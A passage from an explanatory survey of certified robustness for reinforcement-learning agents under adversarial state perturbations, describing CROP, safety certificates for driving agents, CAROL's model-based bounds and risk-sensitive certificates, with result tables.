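3. It plays out every new episode this allows, and the lowest return found so far becomes the bound for that limit.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a chosen limit.

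Greedy Worst-Case Reward follows only one path through such a tree, whereas this search covers them all. Its bound therefore holds against attackers that plan ahead, but only with a chosen level of confidence, because the averages come from samples. The environment must also be deterministic, and the program must be able to replay it. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves in such a game and ignore the screen, so they added randomness to their own Atari tests.

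Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. RADIAL had the highest guaranteed returns on Freeway, followed by the certified version of SA-DQN, which did best on Pong. On Pong, though, no method had a guarantee above zero except at small limits. Over a wide range of limits, the guaranteed return equalled the return under PGD, so no better guarantee was possible there. The penalties help because they reduce the number of actions an attacker can force, which keeps the tree small and removes many of its worst branches.

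Agents on Freeway tolerated the noise needed for averaging at values of σ up to 1.0, but on Pong only values between about 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents. The certified radius on Pong rose and fell in a regular pattern and was larger when the ball was moving towards the paddle. This fits the earlier argument that an action is harder to change when a mistake would lose more value.

CROP also includes a faster bound that needs no tree. If the attack limit per step times the square root of the number of steps equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack. Mu and colleagues object that CROP assumes an attacker who does not react to the agent. But for this bound, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for an attacker who does react.

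### Certifying that no crash occurs

A lower bound on the return may not show whether the agent stayed safe, since a fast drive that ends in a crash may earn as much as a slow, safe one. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that attacks are rare and that safety matters far more than efficiency when they happen. They therefore certify that no attack up to a given size can bring the agent into an unsafe state.

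In the driving simulations, a state is unsafe if the car has crashed or is within one unit of distance of another vehicle. One network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second chooses the action from those positions. The program uses certified bounds to find every position estimate that an attack could cause, and then every action that could follow. It explores the resulting tree for increasing attack sizes, stops as soon as it finds an unsafe state, and returns the last size for which it found none.

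When the attack is limited in how much it can change each pixel, the result is a proof, with no sampling error. The proof requires a known starting state and a deterministic environment that the program can simulate. It also covers only the next 5, 10 or 15 steps, so a car certain to crash at step 16 can still pass. Only a few of the searches reached the limit of 500 states.

Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced useful safety certificates. RADIAL did well in some scenarios and poorly in others. The most consistent method combined the RADIAL loss with a second loss that used certified bounds to keep the position estimates accurate under attack. In all three scenarios, this method earned high rewards when there was no attack and produced good safety certificates.

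### Carrying bounds through a learned model

Robots have continuous actions, so a tree search cannot try each one. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that bounds all possible episodes at once. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and reward. CAROL then passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn to contain every state an attacker could cause.

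They illustrate this with an agent whose state is a single number, starting at 1. Its action equals the number it observes, which the attacker can shift by up to 0.5. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state equals that sum on average.

| Step | True state | Observation and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

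The total reward is therefore between 4 and 8, compared with an average of 6 without an attack. The lower limit holds for any attacker within the radius, including one that plans ahead.

CAROL also uses this limit in training. It computes the gap between the ordinary reward in the model and the guaranteed reward, and raises the weight on this gap whenever the gap exceeds a tolerated loss. RaC later adjusted its weight in the same way. CAROL computes the loss by following the effects of the attack over several steps, while RaC estimates it from a formula with very large constants.

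The guarantee is only as good as the model. Yang and colleagues assume that, for any state and action, the prediction is within a known error of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. They widen each predicted state by that error and subtract

(1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) × C

from the bound, where T is the number of steps and C is a constant. In their experiments 1 − δ was 0.9. After ten steps this factor is already 0.65, because the chance that ten independent predictions are all accurate enough is only 35 per cent. The assumption also has to hold in states where only an attack would lead, and the agent may have little experience of those. A further deduction allows for sampling. With 25 starting states and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations of the sampled bounds.

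The certificates also cover only small attacks and short periods. Yang and colleagues trained with ε between 0.05 and 0.075 but certified at 1/255, or about 0.004. Even at that smaller ε, CAROL had no good guarantee for Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Its guaranteed rewards were still consistently better than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which do not train for a guarantee over several steps.

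This training did not generally reduce the nominal return. The table compares CAROL with MBPO, the algorithm it builds on, and with the two penalties. It gives returns without an attack and under MAD at the training radius.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
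| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

CAROL's nominal return was about a quarter lower than MBPO's on HalfCheetah, higher on Ant and similar on the other two robots. Under the MAD attack, its returns were similar to SA-PPO's on Hopper and Ant. These attack results do not test the guarantee, because MAD is a short-sighted attack.

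### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A guaranteed average can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September 2026, replaces the average return with an exponential utility,

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the return and β is negative. Very low returns make e^(βR) very large, so they dominate the result. Unlike a measure such as the average of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, it still counts every outcome. For β close to zero, it is roughly the average return minus a penalty for variance.

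In the earlier example of the narrow route past the bomb, training with a penalty made mistakes rarer and raised the average return under attack by about 80 points. But with β = −0.1, the exponential utility rises by only 17, from −89.9 to −73.0, because a mistake still does just as much damage.

The certificate adapts the method of Mu and colleagues to this measure. It holds with 99 per cent confidence for a noisy agent facing an attacker with a budget for the whole episode. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for the probability of reaching any given return, so the assumption should not weaken the guarantee.

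The paper also trains agents to maximise the exponential utility, using different values of β. In a simulated moon landing and in cartpole, these agents generally had higher guarantees than agents trained for the average return, particularly at large budgets. This was true even when the guarantee was for the average return. In the moon landing, guarantees improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8, where the agent had become too cautious.

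A machine-maintenance task suggests why some caution helps. The agent observes how worn a machine is and decides whether to repair it. A repair costs 2 in most states and 5 once the machine is completely worn out. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when an attack makes a badly worn machine look slightly better. If it is too risk-averse, it pays for repairs long before the machine needs them.
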